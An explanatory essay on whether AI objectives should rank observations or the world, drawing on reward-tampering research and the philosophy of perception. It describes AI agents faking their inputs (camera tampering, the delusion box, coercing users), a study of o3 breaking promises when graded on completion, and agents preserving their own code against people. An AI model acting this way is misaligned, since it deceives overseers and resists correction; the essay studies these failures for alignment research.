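# Should an AI system's objectives be defined over its observations or over the external world?

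## What an objective can be about

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that ranks outcomes, and a system that has one chooses actions based on the outcomes it predicts. Designers write some objectives as formulas, but a learning system can also acquire one in training that nobody wrote. Broadly, an objective can rank either what reaches the system through its inputs (camera images, text, scores from a grader) or the state of the world that produced those inputs. Inputs are convenient because engineers can record them and compute with them. But people nearly always want a machine to achieve something in the world, such as a clean floor or a patient's recovery.

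*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online wiki about AI alignment, gives the example of a system meant to put one apricot on a plate. The system receives video from a camera in the room, and it receives a reward signal when a human observer, seeing an apricot on the plate, presses a button. As long as the observer presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate, learning to get the signal is the same as learning to put an apricot there. The entry lists four ways the system could get the signal without doing so. It might make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change how pressing the button affects the signal, or take over the reward channel itself. A weak system can do none of this, but the entry warns that a method that works only while the system has no other way to get the signal will stop working as the system becomes able to do more.

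### The agent and its environment

The standard way to describe such a system divides time into steps. At step $t$ the system performs an action $a_t$, say a movement of a robot arm, and receives an observation $o_t$, which for the apricot system is a camera frame together with the state of the reward signal. The world state $s_t$ is how things are outside the input channels. It covers whether an apricot is on the plate, but also whether the observer has dozed off. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use a model with two dependencies, which in these symbols read

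$$s_t \sim \mu(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim \mu(o_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the true environment. The new state depends on the old state and the action, and the observation depends on the new state. The history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$ records everything the system has done and received, and the system must choose its next action based on $h_t$ alone. Terminology varies. For example, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call everything the system receives at a step a "percept" and use "observation" only for the part that is not reward.

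Textbooks often start with an easier case, the Markov decision process, in which the agent observes the state directly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) contrasts it with the partially observed version, where the agent gets only an observation. In the easier case, the observation $o$ and the state $s$ coincide, so nobody has to decide which of them the objective should rank. An agent that sees a room through a camera is in the partially observed case, where intuitions about reward from the easier case may not hold.

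The division into agent and environment is an idealisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are physical parts of the world they act on, notes that such agents have no well-defined input and output channels. The apricot system's camera and cables are in the same room as the plate, and the arm may be able to reach them. Whether there is tape over the lens is a fact about $s$, even if the tape affects only $o$.

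### Four domains for an objective

**The reward signal.** The simplest objective adds up the rewards $r_t$ that arrive as part of the observations. In the apricot case, success is then the arrival of the signal, and the formula doesn't include the plate. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, works this way. It rests on the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. Abel and colleagues point out that this holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of them requires a ranking of every pair of outcomes, which excludes values that a person cannot compare. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns only whether a single number can encode a ranking, and not what may happen to that number on its way to the agent.

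**The observations.** An objective can also score the system's other inputs. The apricot system would then succeed when its camera frames show an apricot on a plate, and an image classifier could score the video without any observer. A more general objective scores whole histories of observations and actions. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, by assigning a utility to each possible history instead of summing rewards.

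**The latent variables of a learned model.** A system that predicts its camera images well may contain quantities that stand for things outside the picture. Such a latent variable, written $z$, might take the value 1 when the model infers that an apricot is on the plate, and it can stay at 1 when somebody turns off the light. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from a research group on AI alignment, describes a model that "knows" of tampering with the camera although nothing on camera shows it. Because a model is usually unsure of its latent variables, Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, averages over their possible values, weighting each by its probability given the history. If the only thing that counts is one yes-or-no variable, worth 1 or 0, the average reduces to

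$$u(h) = P(z = 1 \mid h),$$

which is the model's degree of confidence that the apricot is there.

An objective can be about **the world state**. If the objective is to have an apricot on the plate, the system succeeds when one is there, even if no one sees it and the system's model is wrong about it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats an objective of this kind as the ideal and a utility computed from a learned model as an approximation, because the model is based on a limited history and limited computing power.

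Objectives over the reward signal or the other observations are observation-based, because their value depends only on the observations. An objective over $z$ is model-based, and an objective over $s$ is world-based. A few cases show where the verdicts differ, assuming that the latent variable does track apricots and that the model keeps track of the system's own actions.

| What happens | Reward signal | Camera images | Latent variable | World state |
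|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apricot is on the plate and the observer presses the button | success | success | success | success |
| The plate is empty and the system presses the button itself | success | failure | failure | failure |
| The plate is empty and the system has taped a photograph of an apricot on a plate over the lens | failure | success | failure | failure |
| A wax apricot on the plate fools the observer and the system's model | success | success | success | failure |
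| An apricot is on the plate, the room is dark and the observer has gone home | failure | failure | success, if the model infers that the apricot is still there | success |

The last two columns disagree only over the wax apricot, where the model is mistaken.

### Aboutness and evidence

A common objection to world-based objectives is that a system never has anything but observations to go on. That is a point about evidence, and it does not by itself settle what the objective is about. Hibbard gives a homely illustration. His dogs are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and, since he cannot hear them, believes that they are resting, so he judges them reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and his evidence for it is silence. He adds that he would act to avoid delusions that kept him from having an accurate model of the dogs' state, which would be an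 odd thing to do if silence were what he was after. (He also describes himself as evaluating his motives on his mental model. So the example leaves a harder question open, whether the motive concerns the dogs or his model of them.)

A system with an observation-based objective picks the action $a$ that maximises $E[u(o) \mid h, a]$, the expected score of its future observations given its history $h$. A system with a world-based objective uses the same evidence $h$ but maximises $E[u(s) \mid h, a]$, the expected score of world states. Suppose a system predicts that fetching an apricot has a 90% chance of leaving one on the plate, in view of the camera. It also predicts that taping a photograph over the lens has a 99% chance of producing the right image, while the plate stays empty. If its objective gives 1 to an image of an apricot on the plate and 0 to any other image, it chooses the photograph,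 with an expected score of 0.99 against 0.90 for fetching. If its objective instead gives 1 to an apricot actually being on the plate and 0 otherwise, it chooses fetching, with an expected score of 0.90 against 0 for the photograph. The choices differ only because the objectives do, since the system's history and predictions are the same in both cases.

Everitt and Hutter face the same gap in defining alignment. The designer's utility function ranks sequences of world states, while the agent's ranks histories, so the two are not directly comparable. They convert ("type cast") the designer's function by giving each history the designer's expected utility over the world states that could lie behind it. Misalignment is then the expected difference between the converted function and the agent's own. In principle, then, a function of histories can always stand in for what the designer wants, but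 computing it requires averaging under $\mu$, the true environment, and the agent has only beliefs about $\mu$.

### Intended objective, training signal, learned goal

The designers of the apricot system want an apricot on the plate, and they train the system with a button. Neither their wish nor the button determines what the system pursues after training.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simple formal description of the gap between what a principal wants and the signal an agent receives. The principal looks at the state and issues an inner reward $\check{r} = u(s)$, but the agent receives only $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ represents how the state of the world affects the reward before it reaches the agent. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, then $d_s$ returns 1 whatever inner reward the principal issued. In the apricot case, $\check{r}$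 would be the observer's verdict and $r$ the signal at the system's input. However, the model assumes that the principal has access to $s$ itself, which an observer looking at a wax apricot does not.

A system can also fail to pursue its reward signal when the signal is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a rewarded order alongside an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept collecting negative rewards, even though its observations included its past reward. It still got around obstacles well. Judging by its behaviour, its goal was to follow its partner. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent whenever its behaviour amounts to performing some task well,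 whether or not the agent represents the goal internally. Even in this limited sense of "goal", the experiment is evidence against the assumption that training on a reward signal must produce a system that pursues the signal.

Evidence from language models points the other way. A model pursuing its grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave the copies a coding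 task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had evidently grown during training. The measure does not distinguish a model that treats reward as an end from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

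There is also no agreement on what further training will produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sets out three rival predictions: that powerful systems will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will shape a mixture of context-dependent habits, and that a system may end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these systems could behave well in training. Getting a trained system to have a particular objective is therefore a separate task from deciding what that objective should be about.

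### Tampering and misidentification

Tampering means producing the observation or belief that signals success without achieving the success itself. The apricot system tampers if it presses the button with its own arm while the plate stays empty. The purest case in the literature is the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. But not every change in how inputs relate to the world should count as tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note that this relation changes whenever an agent turns its head. They reserve the term for changes outside the range the designers intended, so someone has to specify that range.

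Misidentification means that the system's objective is about the wrong thing. Suppose that in training the plate held either an apricot or nothing, and the system came to pursue small orange fruit. It later puts a tangerine on the plate. The camera works and nobody has tampered with the button, but the observer sees a tangerine and does not press it. The system has still achieved its own objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar failure in a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to go to the end of the level.

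The two failures can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* classes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, and a system that has learned to pursue the button signal has indeed learned the wrong goal. But the two failures call for different remedies, since locking the button would not prevent the mistake with the tangerine. More varied training might prevent that mistake. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, agents trained on short episodes kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not. But even after training on every kind of fruit, a system may still be able to reach the button.

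### The link with theories of perception

People also receive only inputs, such as light at the eye and pressure on the skin, yet they take themselves to see apricots, and to want apricots rather than apricot-like impressions. Philosophers of perception ask how seeing an apricot is possible. Some hold that perceivers are directly aware only of a sense datum, a mind-dependent item that is present whether or not there is any fruit. Direct realists hold that in ordinary perception, perceivers are directly aware of the fruit itself. These theories concern human awareness, and applying them to an AI system's objective would need a separate defence. But the starting difficulty is much the same, because a hallucinated apricot and a photograph placed over a camera lens both leave the receiver with inputs that could equally have come from a real apricot. An account of how a perceiver can be related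 to the fruit despite this might also indicate how an objective could be related to it.

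## Sense data and the case for objectives over observations

Bertrand Russell opened *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) by asking whether any knowledge is so certain that no reasonable person could doubt it. His first candidate was knowledge of sense data, his term for what people know immediately in sensation, such as colours, sounds and smells. He considered knowledge of tables and other material things less certain, because he had to infer them. An engineer who scores an AI system on camera frames instead of the fruit they show is making a similar choice, because the engineer has the frames but must infer the fruit from them.

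### What sense data are

Russell's main example was a table. As he walked round it, the shape he saw passed through a series of quadrilaterals, and parts of the brown top looked white where they reflected light. He assumed that the real table did not change in these ways, so he concluded that he saw a series of sense data, which the table probably caused, rather than the table itself. In *Perception* (1932), H. H. Price considered what he could doubt when looking at a tomato in good light. He could doubt whether it was a tomato, or a physical object at all, but not that a red, bulging patch was present to him.

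A. J. Ayer (1940) thought the dispute was about language. Suppose a penny looks elliptical from the side. One theorist says the penny stays round and the observer senses an elliptical sense datum. Another says the penny becomes elliptical as the observer moves. They agree on every appearance, so no observation can settle their disagreement. Ayer recommended talking in terms of sense data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), the early theorists mostly agreed that perceivers are directly aware of sense data, that a sense datum has the properties it appears to have, and that each sense datum is private to one person. They also agreed that being aware of a sense datum doesn't involve any judgment about an object beyond it. They agreed less about what kind of thing a sense datum is. Philosophers now usually take sense data to be mental, but Russell in 1912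 considered them neither mental nor physical, and Price also denied that they were mental.

### The arguments from illusion and hallucination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out two arguments that ordinary objects are never what we are directly aware of. The argument from illusion starts from a case where a thing looks different from how it is. Applied to an apricot under blue light, it has these steps:

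1. The apricot looks grey to an observer, although it is orange.
2. When something looks grey to an observer, there is something grey of which the observer is directly aware.
3. The apricot is not grey, so the observer is not directly aware of the apricot.
4. Seeing an apricot in daylight is an experience of the same kind as seeing one under blue light.
5. So in daylight, too, the observer is not directly aware of the apricot.
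6. If observers are not directly aware of objects even when they see them as they are, they never are.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which moves from "something appears F" to "there is something F of which one is aware". The philosopher Howard Robinson named this move the Phenomenal Principle. C. D. Broad defended it as an explanation of why a penny looks elliptical and not some other shape, which he thought would be hard to understand if nothing elliptical were before the mind. Price thought the principle was obvious. He also supported step 4 with cases in which an illusion shades into a true perception. For example, a distant ball looks like a flat disc and comes to look rounded as one walks up to it, with no break at which one sort of object could have replaced another.

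J. L. Austin attacked both steps in lectures published as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). Against step 2, he denied that when a thing looks a certain way, something must actually be that way. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but nobody thinks a straight stick must always look straight, and what one sees is still a stick, partly under water. Against step 4, he pointed out that different kinds of things can look alike. A piece of soap can look just like a lemon, but that is no reason to think soap and lemons are the same sort of thing.

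Philosophers disagree about how much Austin's criticism achieved. Lawlor (2017), in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*, reports that some readers credit him with acute criticisms of the argument, while others think that he and the sense-datum theorists talked past each other. Roderick Chisholm (1957) charged the theorists with the "sense-datum fallacy" of inferring that something is elliptical from the fact that something appears elliptical. But the theorists did have a reason for step 2. Most of them held that perceiving is always directed at some object, and that the object of direct awareness is as it appears. Step 2 follows from these two claims without a fallacy. The alternative is to treat the look of a thing as a way of perceiving it, or as how the experience represents it, so that nothing grey has to exist. Austin's stick example shows that ordinary speech doesn't commit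 anyone to step 2, but not that step 2 is false.

Step 3 has a separate gap. As Craig French and Lee Walters have argued, being aware of something grey that isn't the apricot does not rule out also being aware of the apricot. The argument needs a further premise to exclude this.

The argument from hallucination does without step 2 at the start:

1. Someone who hallucinates an apricot is not directly aware of an apricot, because there isn't one.
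2. For any true perception of an apricot, there could be a hallucination that the subject cannot tell from it.
3. Experiences that the subject cannot tell apart in this way are of the same kind, so the same account must apply to both.
4. So people who really see apricots are not directly aware of them either.

The disputed premise here is the third, which disjunctivists reject. The conclusion is also purely negative, so getting from it to sense data requires a further premise, that every perceptual experience presents some particular thing. Lee (2024) adds this premise in *A Theory of Sense-Data*. He is in a small minority, and notes that the sense-datum theory was among the least popular views on any question in a 2020 survey of philosophers. In his version, sense data are neural states as they appear to the person who has them, and people perceive outer objects by means of sense data rather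 than perceiving the sense data themselves.

Even if one of the arguments worked, it would not show what an objective should rank. A camera's frame is an intermediate item, a file with definite pixel values, and nobody needs the Phenomenal Principle to show that it exists. People who believe in sense data can want things other than sense data. In 1912 Russell believed that a rectangular table caused his sense data, and he could have wanted that table mended. On Lee's view, sense data are how one perceives the fruit, so one can still want the fruit. An argument from sense data to observation-based objectives needs the stronger thesis that talk of apricots has always been about observations.

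### Phenomenalism

Phenomenalism holds that a statement about a material object means the same as some set of statements about actual and possible experiences. "There is an apricot on the plate" would mean, roughly, that anyone who looked would experience an orange, rounded appearance, that anyone who reached out would feel something soft and slightly furry, and so on for every way of checking. Possible experiences are included to cover objects nobody is perceiving, such as an apricot in a closed kitchen.

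Russell moved towards phenomenalism in 1914. Inferring an unseen material table from well-known sense data seemed shaky to him, so he proposed treating the table as a logical construction out of sense data. He filled the gaps with "sensibilia", items of the same kind that would appear from places where nobody is. Broad (1915) replied in *Phenomenalism* that phenomenalism was Russell's ideal but not yet his position, and that Russell was much less of a phenomenalist than he believed. Ayer gave the view its linguistic form in 1940, dropping the unsensed items and speaking only of what people would sense under various conditions.

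For an AI system, the counterpart is a set $A$ of observation sequences such that

$$\text{an apricot is on the plate} \iff (o_1, \dots, o_n) \in A.$$

If a designer could write down such an $A$, and the equivalence held because of what "apricot" means, there would be no need to choose between world-based and observation-based objectives. An objective that gave 1 to sequences in $A$ and 0 to all others would be an objective about apricots. Tampering would be impossible by definition, because a fake that met the whole condition would count as an apricot.

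Even if phenomenalism is true, it doesn't provide this $A$. The experiences in Ayer's analysis can be anybody's, and Russell explicitly relied on other people's sense data as well as his own. The person who bites into the wax apricot has an experience that bears on whether it was an apricot, but a system whose only inputs are one camera and one reward signal may never receive any trace of that bite. So a designer needs to claim that the meaning of "apricot" can be given in terms of what reaches one particular machine, which is a much stronger claim than the phenomenalists made.

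### Why score observations anyway

A designer can have good reasons to score observations without believing any of this. The most practical reason is that a program can compute the score. The agent's history is in memory at every step, so an engineer can write a function of it, run it a million times a day and train on the results. Nobody can do this with the world state, or with Everitt and Hutter's converted utility function, which depends on the true environment $\mu$.

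If the objective is a fixed function of the record, other people can also check the score. Two auditors who disagree about whether the apricot system earned its reward on Tuesday can replay the record and settle it. If the objective depends on a learned model, the same record can yield two scores when the auditors have different models or the model has been updated since Tuesday. Being able to check the score matters for safety as well as convenience, since it lets a designer look up what a system was rewarded for.

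An observation-based objective also needs no prior theory of what exists. A designer who defines an objective over actual apricots has to decide whether a dried apricot, half an apricot or an apricot-plum hybrid counts. The designer also has to choose terms for the definition, and a system that later learns better physics may no longer describe the world in those terms. A condition on pixel values stays well defined whatever the system comes to believe about matter. Price valued the term "sense data" for a similar neutrality. He thought every theory of perception could start from sense data, however far they diverged afterwards.

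A system that has only observations to go on can still have an objective about apricots, because it can use those observations as evidence about the apricots, as the example of the photograph over the lens showed. The bolder argument that such a system can only have objectives about its observations therefore adds nothing to the reasons above.

The strongest reason to define objectives over observations is that, in some tasks, observing success is very nearly the same as succeeding. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem in a formal language, and the observation is the verdict of a proof checker, a program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker receives the full text of the proof, so no part is hidden, and viewing conditions can't make a valid proof look invalid. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give AlphaProof as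 an example. Its training began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and it then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Even here the match isn't perfect. The checker could have a bug, or somebody could have translated the theorem wrongly into the formal language, so that the system proves the wrong statement. But these are a few specific faults that people can look for in advance, whereas there is no obvious end to the list of ways the image of the apricot could fail to match the fruit. Board games are like proofs, since winning at chess means reaching a certain position under the rules, and the program that runs the game has a complete record of the position.

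### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton want to extend this success from proofs and games to the rest of life. They criticize the common practice of training language models on human judgment, in which an expert judges a proposed action before anyone has seen its results. They call this "prejudgement" and argue that it caps performance, because the system can't learn a strategy whose value the expert fails to see. They propose *grounded* rewards, which come from the environment after the system has acted. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, a language tutor from exam results, and a system meant to reduce global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. Human reports can be grounded too, as when a user says whether a cake tasted good after eating it.

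Grounded rewards improve on expert judgment in one respect. An expert who approves of a bad recipe will go on approving of it, whereas people who eat the cake may complain. But a grounded reward is still based on observations. Silver and Sutton describe a reward function as a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. The network receives a heart-rate reading rather than direct access to the heart. Their proposal replaces an opinion about the world with a measurement of it, and a measurement can also fail to match what it is meant to measure.

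Silver and Sutton see part of the difficulty and propose a two-level remedy. At the lower level, the system maximises some combination of grounded signals. At the upper level, user feedback, such as how satisfied the user is, adjusts which signals count and by how much. If a system told to make paperclips begins to alarm people, the reward function can change before paperclip production uses up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they notice someone exploiting them. They add that this approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

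Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with the "Era of Experience" proposal that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks its plan for steering them fails. If the reward depends on steps registered by a wearable tracker, a capable system can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on exam results, the system can bribe or threaten whoever administers the exam. Adding the user's feedback doesn't help, in his view, because the system can force the user to give good feedback, or alter the user so that they do. The proposal has two levels, and he imagines the upper one choosing among reward functions by setting a hundred adjustable weights. If every setting rewards something dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them won't make the system safe. He calls this reading tentative because the proposal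 is brief.

Only one of Byrnes's two kinds of example bears on whether an objective should be about observations. When the tracker is on the paint shaker, it records steps that nobody took, and an objective about actual steps would give that plan no credit. But Byrnes also imagines the system forcing the user to exercise endlessly on pain of death. Those steps are real, so an objective about the world state would reward this plan just as much if it counted only steps. The second example is therefore an argument against any simple objective, including one about the world.

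Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people correct objectives as they go. Byrnes grants that this works today: engineers train a system, see that it does the wrong thing, change the reward and try again. He expects it to stop working once a system can foresee that its programmers might change its reward and plan around them. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that such failures will return in force because reward functions are written in code and not in natural language. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people can correct an objective only if they notice the gap between the signal and actual success while they can still act on it. That may be easy for a step counter, but it is much harder for a measure of "human distress", which the system might reduce by teaching people not to complain.

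### Chisholm's objection

A supporter of observation-based objectives could accept all of Byrnes's examples and reply that the signals were crude, and that the paint shaker calls for a better condition on observations, perhaps a very long one, that excludes paint shakers. The phenomenalist faces the same question of whether such a condition exists, and Chisholm gave a general reason to doubt that it does in *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he held that statements about how things appear to us can be certain, and that they form the foundation of what we know about the world. But he denied that statements about objects could be translated into statements about appearances.

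Chisholm was arguing against C. I. Lewis, who had held that a statement about an object implies statements about what experiences would follow from what actions. If there is really a doorknob in front of me, and I seem to see it and seem to reach for it, then in all probability I will seem to feel it. Chisholm's objection relies on the fact that if a statement $P$ entails a statement $T$, then $P$ together with any further statement $S$ also entails $T$. So $P$ does not entail $T$ if there is an $S$ that is compatible with $P$ and that, together with $P$, makes $T$ false. For the doorknob, he imagined someone who is paralysed but has delusions of moving. This person seems to reach out but never seems to feel anything, although the doorknob is there.

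For the apricot, let $P$ be "there is an apricot on the plate", $T$ be "the next camera frame shows an orange, rounded shape" and $S$ be "the light is off". $P$ and $S$ can both be true, and then the frame is black, so $P$ does not entail $T$. The designer can strengthen $T$ to "the frame shows an orange, rounded shape if the light is on", but then $S$ can be "there is a cloth over the lens". The designer can also require that the lens be clear, the camera point at the plate and the cable be intact. But lights, lenses and cables are objects, and the aim was to replace talk of objects with talk of observations. Each condition therefore needs its own translation, and each translation will need more conditions. Adding "under normal conditions" doesn't solve this, because the phrase stands for the same list of conditions.

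Lewis (1948), in *Professor Chisholm and Empiricism*, answered that his conditionals concerned probability. Something can be very probable given $P$ and very improbable given $P$ and $S$, with no contradiction, so the fact of logic that Chisholm used doesn't apply. That is a fair reply to the argument as a piece of logic. An engineer might also be quite content with probabilities. But the probabilities have to come from somewhere. Write $c$ for the conditions in the room, such as the light and the state of the lens. Then

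$$P(o \mid \text{apricot}) = \sum_c P(o \mid \text{apricot}, c)\, P(c \mid \text{apricot}).$$

Suppose that conditions are good 95% of the time, and that an apricot then produces an orange shape in the frame with probability 0.99, and otherwise with probability 0.01. The overall probability of an orange shape is about 0.94. This number is useful, but it depends on the 95%, which is a fact about lamps and lenses. It also holds only while nobody interferes with them, and the apricot system has an arm. If the arm can reach the lamp, the system can change the probability that links fruit and image. Lewis's reply preserves the idea that observations are evidence for apricots, which nobody doubted, but gives up the reduction of claims about apricots to claims about observations.

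### Three repairs

The designer could put a scale under the plate, add an infrared camera and a device that detects the smell of ripe fruit, and count success only when all of them agree. This makes deception harder. If each of three sensors wrongly reports an apricot one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in a million. But sensors in one room are seldom independent. If they all run to the same computer, and a fault there makes all three report an apricot one time in a thousand, the combined rate is about one in a thousand, and a fourth sensor on the same computer will hardly lower it. Chisholm's argument applies to the longer list of sensors as it did to the first camera, since a jammed scale can read zero with an apricot on the plate. Extra sensors lower the chance of error under conditions the designer has thought of, but readings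 from any number of sensors are still not the same thing as an apricot being on the plate.

Scoring the whole history of observations protects against faked images better than scoring only the latest frame. A photograph taped over the lens may look perfect now, but an earlier frame may show the arm approaching with the tape. A two-week record of an apricot arriving, softening and growing mould is much harder to fake than a single image. But linking one frame to the next still relies on assumptions about objects, such as that nobody swapped the fruit while the light was off.

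There are also differences that no record can contain. Suppose the system packs an apricot in a box, a courier takes the box away, and no news ever comes back. In one case the customer eats the apricot, and in the other the courier drops the box into a river. Every observation the system ever receives is the same in both cases. The designer wanted the customer to have the apricot, but any objective computed from the record must give both cases the same score. (Including the system's own actions in the record doesn't help, since those are the same too.)

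**Observations under other actions.** The remaining repair, and the closest to phenomenalism, is to define an apricot by what the system *would* observe if it acted differently. If it cut the fruit open, the camera would show orange flesh and a stone. If it held a lit match next to the fruit, the fruit would not drip like wax. A wax apricot that looks perfect on camera fails this test even if the system never cuts or heats it. The photograph over the lens also fails, because the image wouldn't change if the arm pushed the plate. This is the best of the three repairs, because much of what we mean by calling something an apricot seems to be how it would respond to such actions.

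Chisholm's paralysed man is a counterexample to the claim that, if the apricot is real, the system will observe a stone whenever it sends the command to cut. The motor may be jammed, in which case no stone appears even though the apricot is real. The designer must then add the conditions that the motor works and the knife is sharp, and each of these needs its own list of conditions.

The repair also means that the objective is no longer observation-based. If the system leaves the apricot whole, its record contains none of the frames that would have followed a cut. An apricot and a good wax copy can produce exactly the same observations as long as nobody touches them, but this objective is meant to score them differently, which by definition an observation-based objective cannot do. To score an uncut apricot, the system must predict what the knife would have uncovered, which requires a model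 of what is on the plate. Russell's sensibilia had a similar drawback, since he had to infer appearances that nobody had sensed. The designer also loses the plain computation and the replayable record that made observations attractive.

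## How objectives over observations reward tampering

If Chisholm was right, any condition on observations that a designer writes down can hold while the plate is empty. This is a greater worry when a system can plan, because it can look for such cases rather than meet them only by accident. Where they are easier to bring about than an apricot on the plate, an objective over observations rewards the system for bringing them about instead. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the extreme case, in which an agent can write its own inputs, and asked which kinds of agent would do so.

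### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau imagined a device between the world and the agent, which they called the delusion box. At each step the world produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the box turns it into the observation that the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is a function from observations to observations, which the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to return a picture of an apricot whatever the camera records. Nothing else in the world can read or alter the program. Ring and Orseau meant the box to represent the large amount of control any real agent has over its immediate surroundings.

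Their main case is a reinforcement learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1 and whose objective is the sum of its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. The argument is easiest to follow in terms of average reward per step:

1. Let $p$ be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that the box exists.
2. Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent programs it to replace every reward with 1. If it doesn't, the attempt earns at least 0. The expected reward is therefore at least $p$.
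3. Suppose the agent leaves the box alone. If the box exists, the agent earns some average $\bar r$ below 1 by ordinary means. If it doesn't, the agent can't earn more than 1. The expected reward is therefore at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$.
4. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when $p > p\bar r + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the apricot system gets a reward of 0.9 per step by fetching apricots, the threshold is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. When the system is 95% sure that the box exists, using the box is worth at least 0.95 per step, and fetching is worth at most $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905$. When it is only 80% sure, using the box is worth at least 0.80 and fetching at most 0.92, so these bounds don't show which is better. If fetching gives a reward of only 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.67. Because the threshold is below 1 whenever $\bar r$ is, a higher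 reward for fetching only delays the switch to the box until the agent is sure enough that the box exists.

These thresholds are probably much too high for a realistic agent, because they are calculated as if the decision were final. Suppose instead that the system has 100 steps left and can go back to fetching after one failed attempt. A successful attempt yields 100. A failed one uses up a single step and leaves $99 \times 0.9 = 89.1$, whereas fetching throughout yields 90. Trying the box is therefore worthwhile if $p$ exceeds about 8%.

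### Which agents use the box

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. A *goal-seeking* agent succeeds when its observations meet some condition, and in their version each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose three suitable observations would meet the condition, but producing them honestly takes ten steps. Using the box is then worth more than $p \times 2^{-3}$ and honest work is worth less than $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box once its suspicion $p$ exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1%.

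A *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to output something monotonous. Like the goal-seeking agent, it blinds itself because it has to overwrite its observations of the world. The reinforcement learning agent can still see the world, because it can overwrite just the reward and let the rest of the observation through.

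The exception is the *knowledge-seeking* agent, whose objective is to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Suppose eight hypotheses remain about the room on the other side of the box. Watching output that the agent wrote itself rules out none of them, because the output would be the same in all eight rooms. With the box off, three well-chosen yes-or-no observations could rule out all but one. Such an agent may try the box to learn how it works, but Ring and Orseau argue that it won't use the box consistently. Their argument covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

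Not all objectives over observations favour tampering. The knowledge-seeking agent's objective doesn't, although its score is also a function of its history. An objective rewards tampering when the agent can get a top score from inputs it has written itself. Most observations a designer would think of rewarding, such as a camera frame with an apricot in it, can be written this way. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard considered its objective too specialised to help people who want agents for other purposes, and proposed computing utility from a learned model instead.

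Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which Hibbard notes are not complete proofs. In particular, they assume that the agent has already explored enough for $p$ to be as high as the argument needs and, in this part of the work, that the agent loses nothing by ignoring the world.

Ring and Orseau later drop the second assumption by letting the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reinforcement learning agent whose box returns 1 at every step can then lose reward only if something replaces its program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. So an agent that no longer pursues apricots may still act on the outside world, for example to keep people away from its computer. For the goal-seeking agent, they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating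 as ways to reach a state in which it could use the box safely.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

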